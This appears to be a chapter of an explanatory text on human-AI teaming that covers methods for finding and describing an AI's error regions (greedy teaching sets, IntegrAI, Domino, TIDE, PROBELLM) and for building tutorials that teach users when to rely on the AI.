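People who know their own weaknesses well would need no teaching examples if they also knew the AI's overall error rate, at least when the AI is strong where they are weak. Mozannar and colleagues guess that people defer where they expect to be wrong. If so, their threshold might be the AI's overall error rate, which is 40% in the toy case. The person is wrong on 67% of A and 25% of B, so they would already defer on A and answer alone on B.

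The radius matters as much as the example. If the person who always defers concludes from the B example that the AI is useless everywhere, they will answer all ten cases alone and make five errors, instead of the four they would have made without the tutorial.

### How close greedy selection gets to the best set

Let L(D) be the number of errors the learner makes after seeing the set of examples D, and L(∅) the number without any teaching. Let D*ₘ* be the *m* examples that the greedy method chooses, and D\* the best possible set of the same size. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, when α = 1,

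L(D*ₘ*) ≤ (1 − 1/e) L(D\*) + (1/e) L(∅)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, so that 1 − 1/e is about 63%. In words, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the reduction in errors that the best set would achieve. If the learner makes 40 errors without teaching and the best set would leave 10, the greedy set leaves at most 21.

The proof requires the reduction in errors to be *monotone*, meaning that adding an example never increases errors, and *submodular*, meaning that an example added to a larger set helps no more than the same example added to a smaller set it contains. So at every step, at least one example from the best set of *m* examples would close at least 1/*m* of the remaining gap between the greedy set's error reduction and the best set's, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *m* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*m*)*ᵐ* of its initial size, which is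 never more than 1/e.

Both properties require every region to be perfectly consistent and the learner to adopt exactly the intended radius. Consistency ensures that overlapping regions never give conflicting advice. The person who sees the B example and then ignores the AI everywhere breaks the rule, because the example has raised their errors. With α below 1, the guarantee may fail for the same reason. The guarantee also covers only the cases from which the designer chose the examples, so the lessons may not work on new ones.

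The researchers also show that a more general version of the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every instance of it efficiently. Here the designer has one collection of cases to teach from, S*ₜ*, and another to measure errors on, S*ᵥ*, and wants the smallest tutorial that brings errors down to a target δ:

minimise |D|, with D ⊂ S*ₜ* and Lᵥ(D) ≤ δ

where Lᵥ counts the learner's errors on S*ᵥ*. To see why this is hard, imagine a learner who always defers and never should. Each teaching example corrects the cases in its region, so getting to zero errors means covering every case with as few regions as possible. This is the *set cover* problem, which computer scientists already knew to be NP-hard.

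Ribeiro and colleagues' method has the same 63% guarantee for the importance of the words it covers, but it did no better than random selection in Lai's tutorials. Such a guarantee is only as useful as the goal it applies to, which for Mozannar's method is the success of a simulated learner.

### Results with simulated learners

In the simulation where they withheld data about the person, Mozannar and colleagues used 15 clusters of HotpotQA questions and gave the AI and the person random error rates in each cluster. The table compares the gaps already given, after 30 examples, with the gaps for a learner who misjudges the radius and for a person who always answers alone.

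| Condition | Gap to the ideal, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full information about the person | 6.38 |
| Prior reliance unknown | 6.90 |
| Learner misjudges the radius | 9.74 |
| Person's error pattern unknown | 13.47 |
| Nothing known about the person, and radius misjudged | 15.12 |
| No teaching | 16.72 |
| Person always answers alone | 19.80 |

When the algorithm has no information about the person and the learner also misjudges the radius, teaching narrows the gap by only 1.6 points, which is well within the variation between the ten random set-ups.

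Not knowing the person's prior reliance reduced performance by only half a point, even though it determined which example was useful in the toy case. This is probably because the tutorial was long enough, with 30 examples for 15 clusters, to teach something about every cluster, whatever the person's habits. The algorithm also replaced the missing data with coin flips, so it treated the person as equally likely to be making the wrong choice anywhere. Prior reliance would probably matter much more in a tutorial with only a few examples.

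The researchers compared their method with random choice, k-medoids, Ribeiro and colleagues' selection method, and a method that picks examples to help people predict the AI's errors. With strictly consistent regions, their method did much better than all four. The examples had to concentrate on the few clusters where the learner's habit was wrong, and the other methods weren't designed to find those clusters. When the radius was free to vary, learners needed fewer examples and the margin shrank.

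A second simulation used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with an AI that was right on 90.46% of the test images. The simulated person was always right on six classes and guessed at random on the other four. Before teaching, this person followed the AI unless its stated confidence was below 50%, which gave a team accuracy of 90.98%.

| Teaching examples | Greedy selection | K-medoids |
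|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.3% | 94.58% |
| 8 | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| 14 | 96.5% | 96.5% |

Four well-chosen examples therefore gave nearly all of the benefit, as the ideal score was 97.91%. Someone who always deferred to the AI, knowing only its overall accuracy, would have scored 90.46%, and the best possible cutoff on the AI's confidence would have given 93.94%. So a simulated learner gains clearly more from regions than from overall accuracy or a confidence cutoff. But this simulated learner was perfect on six classes and very poor on the other four, and few real people have such clear-cut strengths.

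K-medoids had caught up by 14 examples. The toy case suggests this is because there is no need to choose between clusters when a tutorial has room for all of them. Careful selection mainly reduces the number of examples needed, which matters because people have limited patience.

The greedy method's advantage also mostly disappeared in a later comparison on real data. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used ten regions on each of four data sets, with real AI models and prior reliance set at random. On traffic lights, a simulated person following the advice for the greedy method's regions had an error rate of 18.9%, against 19.0% for clusters from *k-means*, a standard grouping algorithm similar to k-medoids. The respective rates were 46.1% and 45.3% on exam questions, 23.8% and 23.2% on everyday photographs, and 20.0% for both on the sentiment of short texts. Random prior reliance may have put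 the greedy method at a disadvantage, because it left no systematic bad habit for the examples to correct.

### How far real people fit the model

All of these simulated learners fit the assumptions of the method that teaches them. They measure similarity as the algorithm does, never forget an example, and apply each lesson throughout its region, using the exact radius except where the researchers added noise. The simulations show that the algorithm finds good examples for such learners, but not that people learn this way. In the same 2021 paper, only about half of the crowdworkers who took a tutorial on a simulated AI wrote down the right lessons. Stringham and colleagues likewise found that people have trouble matching cases to descriptions of an AI's failures, a step the simulated learners perform automatically.

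An experiment with a different learner model gives more direct evidence about people. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) asked people to predict which of two categories an image classifier would choose. Four examples, two from each category, appeared beside the image. The researchers simulated the learner with an image-recognition network, and the most helpful examples were those most likely to lead this network to the classifier's answer.

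Among the 419 people who saw examples, the ones the model rated as more helpful improved predictions when the classifier was right but made no detectable difference when it was wrong. People tended to assume the classifier would classify images as they did, especially in familiar categories, and examples alone did little to change this. Heatmaps of the parts of the image that influenced the classifier helped people anticipate its errors but made them somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers.

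The experiment showed examples alongside each decision, so it did not test a tutorial. Participants also predicted the classifier's answer instead of choosing whether to defer to it. It is still encouraging that a model of the learner could partly predict which examples would help real people. But the model failed to do this for the classifier's errors, which a tutorial most needs to teach people who defer too much.

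For their 2023 tutorial, Mozannar and colleagues first found the regions, then picked a random case from each, choosing only among cases where the region's advice was right. They no longer optimised the choice of individual examples.

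## Finding error regions automatically and putting them into words

Because other people had already sorted the questions by subject or school standard, Stringham and colleagues could check whether a model's errors cluster. Most AIs work on cases that nobody has labelled like this, and existing labels may not match an AI's weak spots. In those situations, the designer needs a program that finds the regions. Users can't learn a cloud of points in an embedding, so the designer also needs a *region description*, a sentence that describes which cases belong to the region.

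### Slice discovery

*Slice discovery* is the automatic search for groups of cases, or slices, on which a model performs badly. A useful slice must contain unusually many errors, and its cases must share something a person could name. Collecting all of the AI's errors meets only the first requirement. Clustering the cases by similarity may meet only the second, because clusters form around whatever varies most in the data. For example, road images might split into city streets and highways even if the AI is equally accurate on both.

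Domino, a method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues published in 2022, looks for both properties at once. It uses embeddings from a model trained on images and text together, so a photograph of a wet road at night lies close to the words "wet road at night". It then fits a *mixture model*, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points and estimates where each cloud lies. An ordinary mixture model uses only the positions of the points, but Domino also uses the right answer and the AI's prediction for each case, so cases tend to share a cloud if they look alike and the AI treats them alike. Because text and images share one space, Domino can describe a cloud by finding phrases near its middle.

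Such tools mainly help developers who want to repair a model, and they leave out the person who will work with it.

### The data IntegrAI needs

IntegrAI, the method in the 2023 paper by Mozannar and colleagues, searches for regions where a piece of advice would improve on what people already do. For every case, it needs the right answer, the AI's answer, the person's answer without the AI, and the person's prior reliance on the AI. The designer has to collect the last two in separate studies, one without the AI and one with it. In the driving study, the researchers counted each participant's press of a "Use AI" button as prior reliance.

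Few designers can collect two human judgments on each of several thousand cases. Mozannar and colleagues collected them for 400 road images, from 25 people. They then trained *random forests*, a standard prediction method, to predict what people would have done with the other images, and adjusted the predictions so that the overall rates matched the real ones. Most of the human data behind the driving regions were therefore predictions. The search depends on knowing which images are hard for people, and matching the overall rates doesn't ensure that the predictions identify the right ones.

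### A region as a centre, a radius and a scaling

IntegrAI turns each case into an embedding *e* and attaches the AI's advice *a*, also written as numbers. A region has a centre *c*, a radius γ and a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the combined list. A case belongs to the region if

‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < γ

where ∘ multiplies each number by its own weight and the bars measure the length of the result. Here γ is a true distance, so a larger γ means a larger region.

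The weights let a region ignore differences that don't matter. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for darkness and one for wetness. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few with such a clear meaning.) The region's centre is at (0.9, 0.8) and its radius is 0.2. A dark, fairly dry scene at (0.8, 0.3) is 0.51 from the centre if both weights are 1, so it falls outside. If the weight for wetness drops to 0.2, the distance shrinks to 0.14 and the scene falls inside. The region now covers dark scenes almost regardless of how wet they are.

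A region can be defined partly by the AI's advice, for example "night scenes where the AI reports no traffic light". A user can recognise such a region as long as the AI's answer is on the screen.

Each region comes with one piece of advice, either to defer to the AI or to answer alone. The value of the region is its *gain* over prior reliance:

G = Σ (loss under prior reliance − loss under the region's advice)

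summed over the cases in the region. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the gain is the number of errors that the advice prevents. In the earlier example of 100 night scenes on wet roads, the AI makes 65 errors and the person would make 30. Advising people to answer alone there gains 35 if they used to defer every time, and nothing if they already ignored the AI.

The designer also sets a minimum and maximum region size, a minimum gain, and the consistency requirement α from the 2021 method. In the offline tests of team error, a region had to contain between 1% and 50% of the cases and prevent at least two errors. Two errors is a low minimum with about 7,000 training images, since a region of 70 or more images could easily prevent that many by luck.

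A high α in the consistency requirement favours lessons about when to ignore the AI, which is a problem if users rely on it too little. The 2023 paper labels a case "defer" only if the AI is right and the person is wrong. It labels every other case "answer alone", including those that both get right. In region A of the earlier example, the AI is right on 95% of cases and the person on 70%, so only 28.5% of the cases are labelled "defer". If α were 80%, region A would fail the requirement, although deferring is clearly the best policy there. Region B would pass, with 89.5% of its cases labelled "answer alone".

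### Adding regions one at a time

IntegrAI builds up its set of regions in rounds:

1. For each case, calculate how much each piece of advice would save compared with the current rule. In the first round, the current rule is prior reliance.
2. For each piece of advice, search for the centre, radius and weights that give the largest total gain within the limits.
3. Keep the better of the two regions if its gain is large enough, and add it to the rule.
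4. Repeat until there are enough regions, or until the allotted rounds run out.

The search in step 2 improves a region through many small adjustments. With a sharp boundary, a slightly larger radius usually adds no new cases, so the result doesn't show which adjustments would help. IntegrAI therefore uses a soft boundary during the search, where a case near the edge counts as partly inside. It also turns the limits on size and consistency into penalties, so a region can break them slightly, but this lowers its score. The search can still end at a mediocre region, so it tries 20 starting centres, chosen from the typical cases of up to 100 clusters, and continues from the most promising one.

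Each round measures gain over the current rule, so a new region that only repeats what earlier regions taught adds no gain. As in the 2021 learner model, a vote among overlapping regions decides a case, and the user's prior reliance on the AI applies outside all regions.

### Drafting and revising the description

The second part of IntegrAI uses a language model to describe each region. Every case first needs a text version, such as a caption or a summary of its recorded features. The language model receives the texts of 15 random cases inside the region and five outside it, and writes a short sentence that should let a person tell the two groups apart.

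The program then looks for cases that expose weaknesses in the sentence. It embeds the sentence and finds the case outside the region that is most similar to the sentence, and the case inside the region that is least similar. The outside case may show that the sentence is too broad, and the inside case may show that it has missed something. The program adds both cases to the lists, and the language model writes a new sentence. The designer chooses how many times to repeat this.

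Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the process with a region of images showing highways at night with no cars. The first draft of the description was "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather". It left out the absence of cars because captions mention cars when they are present but don't mention when there are none. The search then found an image outside the region that was close to the draft, a city street at night with many cars. It also found an image inside the region, a highway at night in clear weather. The next draft contrasted a clear highway with busy city streets, and the following one described an "uncongested highway" at night in various weather conditions.

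The contrast with the busy street let the language model infer something that no single caption contained. But the model can only use differences that appear in the captions. If the AI fails because of glare and the captions never mention glare, more rounds won't help. The reverse problem is also possible, since a caption may contain details that a user can't make out in the image.

### How well the regions performed

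Mozannar and colleagues also tested IntegrAI and Domino in the four-data-set comparison where their 2021 method had little advantage. On road images, the simulated person's error rate was 17.8% with IntegrAI's regions and 18.9% with Domino's. On exam questions, it was 45.3% with IntegrAI's and 48.1% with Domino's, though IntegrAI did no better there than k-means. IntegrAI and Domino were almost level on everyday photographs (22.6% and 22.7%) and on the sentiment of short texts (20.2% and 20.0%).

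The road result is a real but small improvement. The simulated person was wrong on 20% of the images and the AI on about 22%. Using ten regions reduced the error rate by 2.2 percentage points compared with the person always answering alone.

These tests are also weak evidence on whether human data improve the regions. In three of the four tasks, the simulated person was equally likely to be right on every case, so there were no strong or weak areas to discover. Only the sentiment task used answers from real annotators, and IntegrAI had no advantage there. Prior reliance was random, so there were no habits for the method to correct.

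In another test, the researchers planted regions in the data and checked whether the methods could find them. The simulated AI and the simulated person each had four regions based on recorded features, such as clear weather or night. Each was right 95% of the time in its good regions, 60% in its bad ones and 75% elsewhere. The main score was the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of cases belong together. A perfect match scores 1, and random grouping scores about 0.

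| Method | Road images | Exam questions | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Domino | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| K-means | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Greedy method from 2021 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

IntegrAI did best on two of the three tasks, but no method came close to recovering the planted regions, and on road images all of them were near chance. IntegrAI led on all three tasks by a second measure, the Fowlkes–Mallows index, which doesn't correct for chance. The regions were hard to recover because they could overlap and the AI was often right even in its bad ones. The consistency requirement may also have hurt IntegrAI, since α was 80% in this test and only 38% of cases would carry the label "defer" where the AI was right 95% of the time and the person 60%.

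The two tests together suggest that a region can prevent errors without matching any real category. For example, a region that combines half of the daytime scenes with some of the highways might prevent errors, but no short sentence would describe it accurately. A person who learned the nearest simple rule would apply the advice to a different set of cases. Mozannar and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that future methods should find and describe regions jointly, keeping only those with a clear description.

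### How well the descriptions performed

To test the descriptions separately, the researchers gathered photographs containing each of 73 kinds of object and checked whether each method could name the shared object from the captions. For photographs containing apples, the language model answered "fruit" when it saw only cases from inside the group, but "apple" once it also saw cases from outside and had five rounds of revision.

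Outside cases and revision improved the average score modestly. On a scale where 100 means that two texts have the same embedding, similarity to the right name was 65.1 without outside cases and 67.0 with them, and the standard errors were about 3. After five rounds of revision it fell to 66.0, but after ten it reached 68.0. SEAL, an earlier tool that also uses a language model to label clusters, scored 44.1, so most of the gain over SEAL did not depend on outside cases or revision. The test was easier than the real task because each group had exactly one defining object and the answer was a single word.

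Automatic scores become less reliable as descriptions get longer. SEAL described the region of empty highways at night as "Highway Nighttime Weather Conditions". This scored higher on standard captioning measures than IntegrAI's description, even though IntegrAI's included the lack of traffic, the one detail that separates this region from other highways at night.

The descriptions that participants read in the driving study were much worse than these examples. One covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit almost any road image. Another included scenes by day or night with cars, traffic lights and signs. Seven of the ten mentioned traffic lights, but the task was to decide whether the image contained a traffic light, so participants had to solve it before they could use the description. The researchers had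 given the language model an earlier instruction, and they now recommend one that asks for no more than 20 words and includes an example. The driving tutorial still raised team accuracy, so it's doubtful that the written rules caused the improvement.

The descriptions for exam questions were clearer, probably because IntegrAI also had the subject names. They included marketing, anatomy, and psychology and neuroscience. But one of the 11 listed descriptions covered questions on topics as varied as algebra, biology, public relations and statistics.

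### Four methods and a list of known weaknesses

Stringham and colleagues tested description methods against the groups that had passed their cutoff for error ratio. Because people had already labelled these groups, the researchers knew what a good method should find. They compared four methods, all of which used GPT-4o to write the descriptions:

- *Direct prompting* gives the language model all the questions that the AI got wrong and asks what they have in common.
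- *D5* shows the language model both wrongly and rightly answered questions and asks how they differ. It then checks each proposed description against individual questions.
- *IntegrAI* finds regions in an embedding and describes them by contrast with outside cases.
- *Mapper graphs* divide an embedding into small overlapping clusters and link those that share cases. The method merges linked clusters when this raises the product of coverage and error ratio, and the language model then describes the results.

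Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). A method's score is the average of the best rating for each known group. A human judge who rated the direct-prompting descriptions differed from o3-mini by 0.05 points on average.

| AI and questions | Known groups | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
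| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school maths | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school maths | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, school maths | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school maths | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

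Direct prompting did best overall, with most scores between 3 and 4.5, even though it is the simplest method and uses no correct answers. IntegrAI tied with it for GPT-4o and beat it for Claude 3 Sonnet. When the methods were also given the AI's written reasoning, IntegrAI reached its highest score, 3.25 for Claude 3 Opus, where direct prompting fell to 3.00. Adding the reasoning raised some scores and lowered others. When scores fell, the descriptions had often shifted from a problem's topic to its complexity or number of steps.

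On this scale, Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions scoring 4 were generally detailed enough to teach, those scoring 3 often left out something important and could mislead, and those scoring 2 were too far off to use. For a standard on multiplying and dividing fractions, a description that scored 4 specified problems that multiply or divide a mix of fractions and whole numbers, while one that scored 3 described word problems with several operations on fractions. No method produced a description that scored 4 for virology. The closest was about understanding biological or biochemical mechanisms, which would cover much of medicine.

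The results may be unfair to IntegrAI. It is meant to find regions where people use the AI badly, but Stringham and colleagues had no human data and ran it on the fixed assumption that the AI was always good enough. The known groups also reflected only the AI's errors. A method that found a real weakness with no matching label would get no credit.

The scoring may also overstate how well direct prompting works. It rewards finding the known groups but doesn't penalise false descriptions, which could teach users to distrust the AI where it is reliable. The high scores for MMLU mathematics deserve particular caution because every subject there had passed the cutoff, so a method could score well by just listing the subjects.

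### Newer ways to find failures

Tools from late 2025 and 2026 search more widely, but they produce different kinds of output, some much easier to turn into lessons than others.

*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses IntegrAI's order by starting with the descriptions. A language model receives a set of questions and their reference answers, but not any AI's responses, and proposes several rules for splitting the set. It then sorts the questions by each rule. The program uses the AI's results only after this sorting, to choose the most informative split. It can split each resulting group again, which produces a tree of groups that already have descriptions.

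For a single AI, a split is informative if it makes the results within each group more uniform. TIDE measures this by how much the split reduces the variance. For right and wrong answers, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI's accuracy. In the traffic-light example, the variance over all scenes is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Splitting off night scenes on wet roads gives a weighted average variance of 0.75 × 0.0475 + 0.25 × 0.2275 = 0.0925, a drop of 0.0675. A split into two groups with 80% accuracy in each would produce no drop. TIDE also penalizes splits with one very small group, because its accuracy is hard to estimate.

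Chen and colleagues built trees from half of the questions in four benchmarks and tested them on the other half. Groups that looked weak in the first half mostly kept their ranking in the second. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-5.4 was right 73.3% of the time overall but only about 41% of the time in the groups that TIDE flagged as weak. The gap was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where it was right 85.2% of the time overall and 79.6% in the weak groups. TIDE's weak groups would therefore make good lessons for BBH but probably not for MMLU-Pro.

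Finding the weak groups required looking at the AI's results. When Chen and colleagues chose at random among the language model's proposed splits, accuracy in the weak groups was only 1.5 points below the overall figure, compared with 13.6 points for the full method. Most sensible ways of dividing up the questions are evidently little help in finding where an AI fails. A designer who only asks a language model for likely weak spots may therefore get topics that sound plausible but are wrong.

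*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions to find failures. Its program alternates between exploring new topics and varying questions that the AI has already failed, and it checks the correct answers with web searches and code. It then groups the failures and has a language model describe each group. As in IntegrAI, the language model receives contrasting cases. In *PROBELLM*, these are failures near the edge of a group, paired with the most similar questions that the AI answered correctly. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this method produced ten groups of failures, compared with four from existing benchmarks.

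The program outputs a list of failure patterns described in words, with examples, which looks close to what a tutorial needs. But the groups reflect how the AI fails as well as what the question is about, so a user may not recognise them before seeing the answer. Because the program searches for failures, its error rates of 31% to 90% also don't show how often users would meet failures. In one comparison of five models, 32% to 51% of the failures fitted no group. A designer would still have to measure coverage and error ratio on ordinary cases.

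In Saban's *FailureScope*, GPT-5.4 labels each group from five typical examples. Besides the groups that mix benchmarks, the same method found a group in longer conversations, which users might recognise. All five models in that test failed all 162 tasks in the group, most of which came late in a conversation. Users can easily see how long a conversation is, but they would also need to know which kinds of request are affected.

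Two other tools train one AI to ask questions that another gets wrong. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the questioner sees a photograph and earns a reward for a valid question that the other model answers wrongly. The reward is larger if the question differs from earlier ones. Training the questioner raised the other model's failure rate on valid questions from 32.2% to 47.6%. The output is a large set of failed questions, sorted by the skills they require. Some of these skills would make recognisable error regions, such as reading signs, where all three models tested failed about half or more of the questions.

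The reward for variety is more useful to developers than to tutorial designers. Without it, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates, such as questions starting with "How many". Jain and colleagues want broad coverage, so they reasonably treat this repetition as a fault. In a tutorial, however, a simple type of question that the AI often gets wrong could be the best lesson.

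*Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trains a questioner that can alter the image as well as ask about it. Training raised the share of its attempts that exposed an error in a small vision-language model from 21.4% to 91.1%. The questioner generates pairs of questions and images, and it found more than 20 types of failure. The researchers used such pairs to retrain the models, and a developer who can remove a weakness this way has less need to warn users about it. The altered images may also differ from anything users will encounter.

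None of these five tools appears to have been tested with end users, though people did check some of the output. In Jain's study, crowdworkers agreed with the automatic judge on 80% of decisions about whether a question was valid and on 75% of decisions about whether the answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues report that human judges found the failure patterns coherent and useful for diagnosis. These checks support the claim that the failures are real, but they don't show that someone who reads the descriptions will recognise new failures of the same kind.

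### Drawing conclusions from a slice

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people reach correct conclusions from automatically discovered slices. Fifteen participants looked at 40 slices from two slice discovery algorithms and formed hypotheses about where an object-detection model did badly. The algorithms helped somewhat more than a naive baseline, but participants still had trouble forming correct hypotheses. The study was too small to show precisely how much the algorithms helped.

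A group of images is hard to describe because the images have many things in common. Ten night scenes on wet roads may also all show city streets, and users can tell whether the city matters only by comparing them with images outside the group. The crowdworkers in Mozannar's 2021 study faced a similar problem when they wrote their own lessons. With a ready-made description, users don't have to write one themselves, but the language model that writes it can also choose a shared feature that doesn't matter, and users who trust the description may not notice.

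### Sorting fresh cases by a description

A designer can test a draft description by having people use it to sort cases. These should be cases that weren't used to find the region or write the description. The sorters see what a user would see, read the description, and decide whether each case belongs in the region. The designer then compares the AI's error rate on the cases sorted into the region with its error rate on the rest, and checks how well people do without the AI on the cases sorted into the region.

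Suppose people use the description "night scenes on wet roads" to sort 400 new road scenes. They correctly include 60 of the 100 scenes in region B and wrongly include 30 of the 300 in region A.

| | True region B | Scenes sorted in by people | Scenes sorted in by a vague description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenes | 100 | 90 | 360 |
| Errors by the AI | 65 | 40.5 | 72 |
| Errors by a person alone | 30 | 27 | 108 |
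| Errors saved by answering alone | 35 | 13.5 | −36 |

The AI is wrong on 65% of the scenes in the true region but on only 45% of the scenes that people sort into it. The lesson is still worthwhile, because answering alone would prevent 13.5 errors, or raise team accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. In the last column, the description is so vague that people include 90% of the scenes from each region. The AI's error rate on those scenes is 20%, the same as everywhere else, and following the advice to answer alone would add 36 errors.

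The test needs enough cases to be informative. If people judge that 90 cases match the description, an error rate of 45% has a margin of about ten points either way. With 20 cases, the margin is about 22 points. Having several people sort the same cases also helps. If they often disagree about which ones match, the description is too loose, even if the average result looks good.

A language model can do a first round of sorting much more cheaply. For D5, Stringham and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each proposed description fitted individual questions. Chen and colleagues sorted MMLU-Pro questions with a tree built from MMLU. GPT-5.4's accuracy in the weak groups was 7.8 points below its overall accuracy, so the descriptions still picked out harder questions in a new set. For Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was only 1.6 points.

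A language model may recognise a virology question that a user would not, or read a caption when the user has only a blurred image. It is therefore better suited to rejecting bad draft descriptions than to approving good ones, and people like the eventual users should decide which cases fit any description that survives. The designer should then base the advice on the cases those people say fit, because users will follow the advice on those cases. If the advice no longer helps on them, the designer can rewrite the description and test it on another fresh set of cases, or drop the region.

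## Building the lessons

Once people can apply a region's description, the designer can turn it into a lesson. Mozannar and colleagues tried one kind of lesson in their 2021 paper and another in their 2023 paper. The two differ mainly in who writes the rule. In both, the user works on a real case from the region before learning anything about the region as a whole.

### Rules that users write

In the 2021 study, Mozannar and colleagues gave users a passage from Wikipedia and a question about it. Users could answer the question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. They couldn't see the AI's answer before choosing, so they had to decide based on how well they expected the AI to do.

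After choosing, the user saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. The user then saw the two cases that mark the region's edge, with important words highlighted, and a list of the ten words with the most weight across the region. Finally, the user wrote a sentence describing the region and saying whether to trust the AI there. After nine lessons, users answered 15 new questions without feedback, with their own sentences on screen beside the passage.

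Writing a rule makes users think about the case, leaves them with notes, and shows the designer what users have understood. After the first lesson, one participant correctly wrote, "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another wrote that it "isn't good at multi-faceted questions about continental species", which fitted the example but was far too narrow. A third suspected that the AI did better when the question repeated exact phrases from the passage.

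However, about half of the participants wrote wrong rules, which they kept seeing while they worked. They had little chance to notice their mistakes during the lessons, because they answered only one question per region, and a rule that is too narrow still fits that question.

### A card and a supplied rule

In the 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues supplied the rules. Users first practised the task without the AI, then read a *human-AI card*, a short summary of what the AI does and how well both the AI and people perform.

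In the driving study, participants read a card saying that the AI takes a blurry image and predicts whether it contains a traffic light. It draws a box around any light it finds and gives a confidence score. It was trained on road images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area to detect traffic lights and other objects. The AI was right on 78% of images and people on 72%. The card also listed the AI's accuracy on six kinds of image: 90% with more than five traffic lights, 62% with one to four, 86% with none, 83% with no cars, 75% in daytime or overcast weather, and 76% with few pedestrians.

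The largest differences on this card are hard to use because they depend on how many traffic lights the image contains, and users are still trying to work out whether it contains any. A user could still calculate a useful rule from them. About half of the images contained a traffic light, so if the AI was right on 86% of the images without one and 78% of all images, it must have been right on about 70% of the images with one. In 100 images, it would then correctly report a light in 35 and wrongly report one in 7, making it right 83% of the time when it reported a light. It would correctly report no light in 43 and miss one in 15, making it right only 74% of the time when it reported none. Users can see the AI's answer, so they can apply the rule of looking harder when it reports no light, but few will work that rule out from the card.

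The figures for daytime scenes and for scenes with few pedestrians are so close to 78% that users have no obvious reason to act differently. The researchers listed subgroups whose accuracy differed significantly from the average, but didn't correct for the number of subgroups they had tested. They acknowledge that many of the differences might not remain significant after such a correction.

The card for the exam questions was much easier to apply. It gave the AI's accuracy by subject, from 42% on global facts and 43% on machine learning to 85% on management and marketing and 86% on psychology and sociology. Users can usually tell what subject a question is about, so this card already shows them where the AI is more likely to fail and leaves less for the lessons to add.

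After the card, each lesson has three steps:

1. The user sees a case from the region with the AI's answer, and either uses that answer or gives their own.
2. The user learns whether they were right and whether the AI was.
3. The user learns that the case belongs to a larger region, and sees its description, the advice, how accurate the AI and people are there, and a gallery of other cases.

One lesson on the exam questions advised users to rely on the AI for questions about marketing, including pricing, branding and advertising. It reported that the AI answered 92% of these correctly and people answered 40%.

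At the end, users repeat the lessons in which they gave a wrong answer, as in language-learning apps such as Duolingo. This saves time, but users may skip lessons they haven't learned, because someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time. Asking users to apply each lesson's rule to a new case would better show which lessons they need to repeat.

Users who receive a rule don't have to work it out, but they may read it without thinking, and the rule may be bad, as many of the driving descriptions were. Neither study tried combining the two approaches, which a designer could do by having users write down their own guess before they see the supplied rule. Any difference between the guess and the rule would show users what they had misunderstood.

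### What to tell users about the AI

The human-AI card drew partly on *Hello AI* (2019), for which Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted the reasons behind each prediction, but they also wanted to know from the start the AI's strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its point of view on questions of judgement. They compared this with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

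The driving card covers the AI's objective and some of its strengths and limitations, but nothing on it directly describes the AI's point of view. For a traffic-light AI, this might be whether it tends to miss lights or to report ones that aren't there. Based on the figures above, it misses about twice as many lights as it falsely reports.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) say that descriptions of how an AI performs on a group of cases should be actionable, simple and significant.

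An actionable description helps people decide whether to overrule the AI and, if so, how. In one of the paper's examples, an image-captioning system often describes mountain climbing as skiing. A user who knows this can tell when to doubt a caption and what the right answer probably is. The advice to "answer alone" covers only whether to overrule the AI, so it helps only people who can do the task without the AI.

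In the AI's weak regions, users usually do better by judging for themselves than by reversing its answer, which they may be tempted to do when there are only two possible answers. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 35% of night scenes on wet roads, so someone who always reversed its answer would be right on 65%, compared with 70% for someone who looked at the road.

The case for simple descriptions rests partly on the assembly-line game by Bansal and colleagues, in which players did better when a simple rule separated the AI's failures from its successes. Cabrera and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people who saw more details about a model were worse at detecting its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in.

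A description is significant if it covers behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. People who constantly see warnings start to ignore them (alert fatigue), and extra information can make a task harder to learn and perform.

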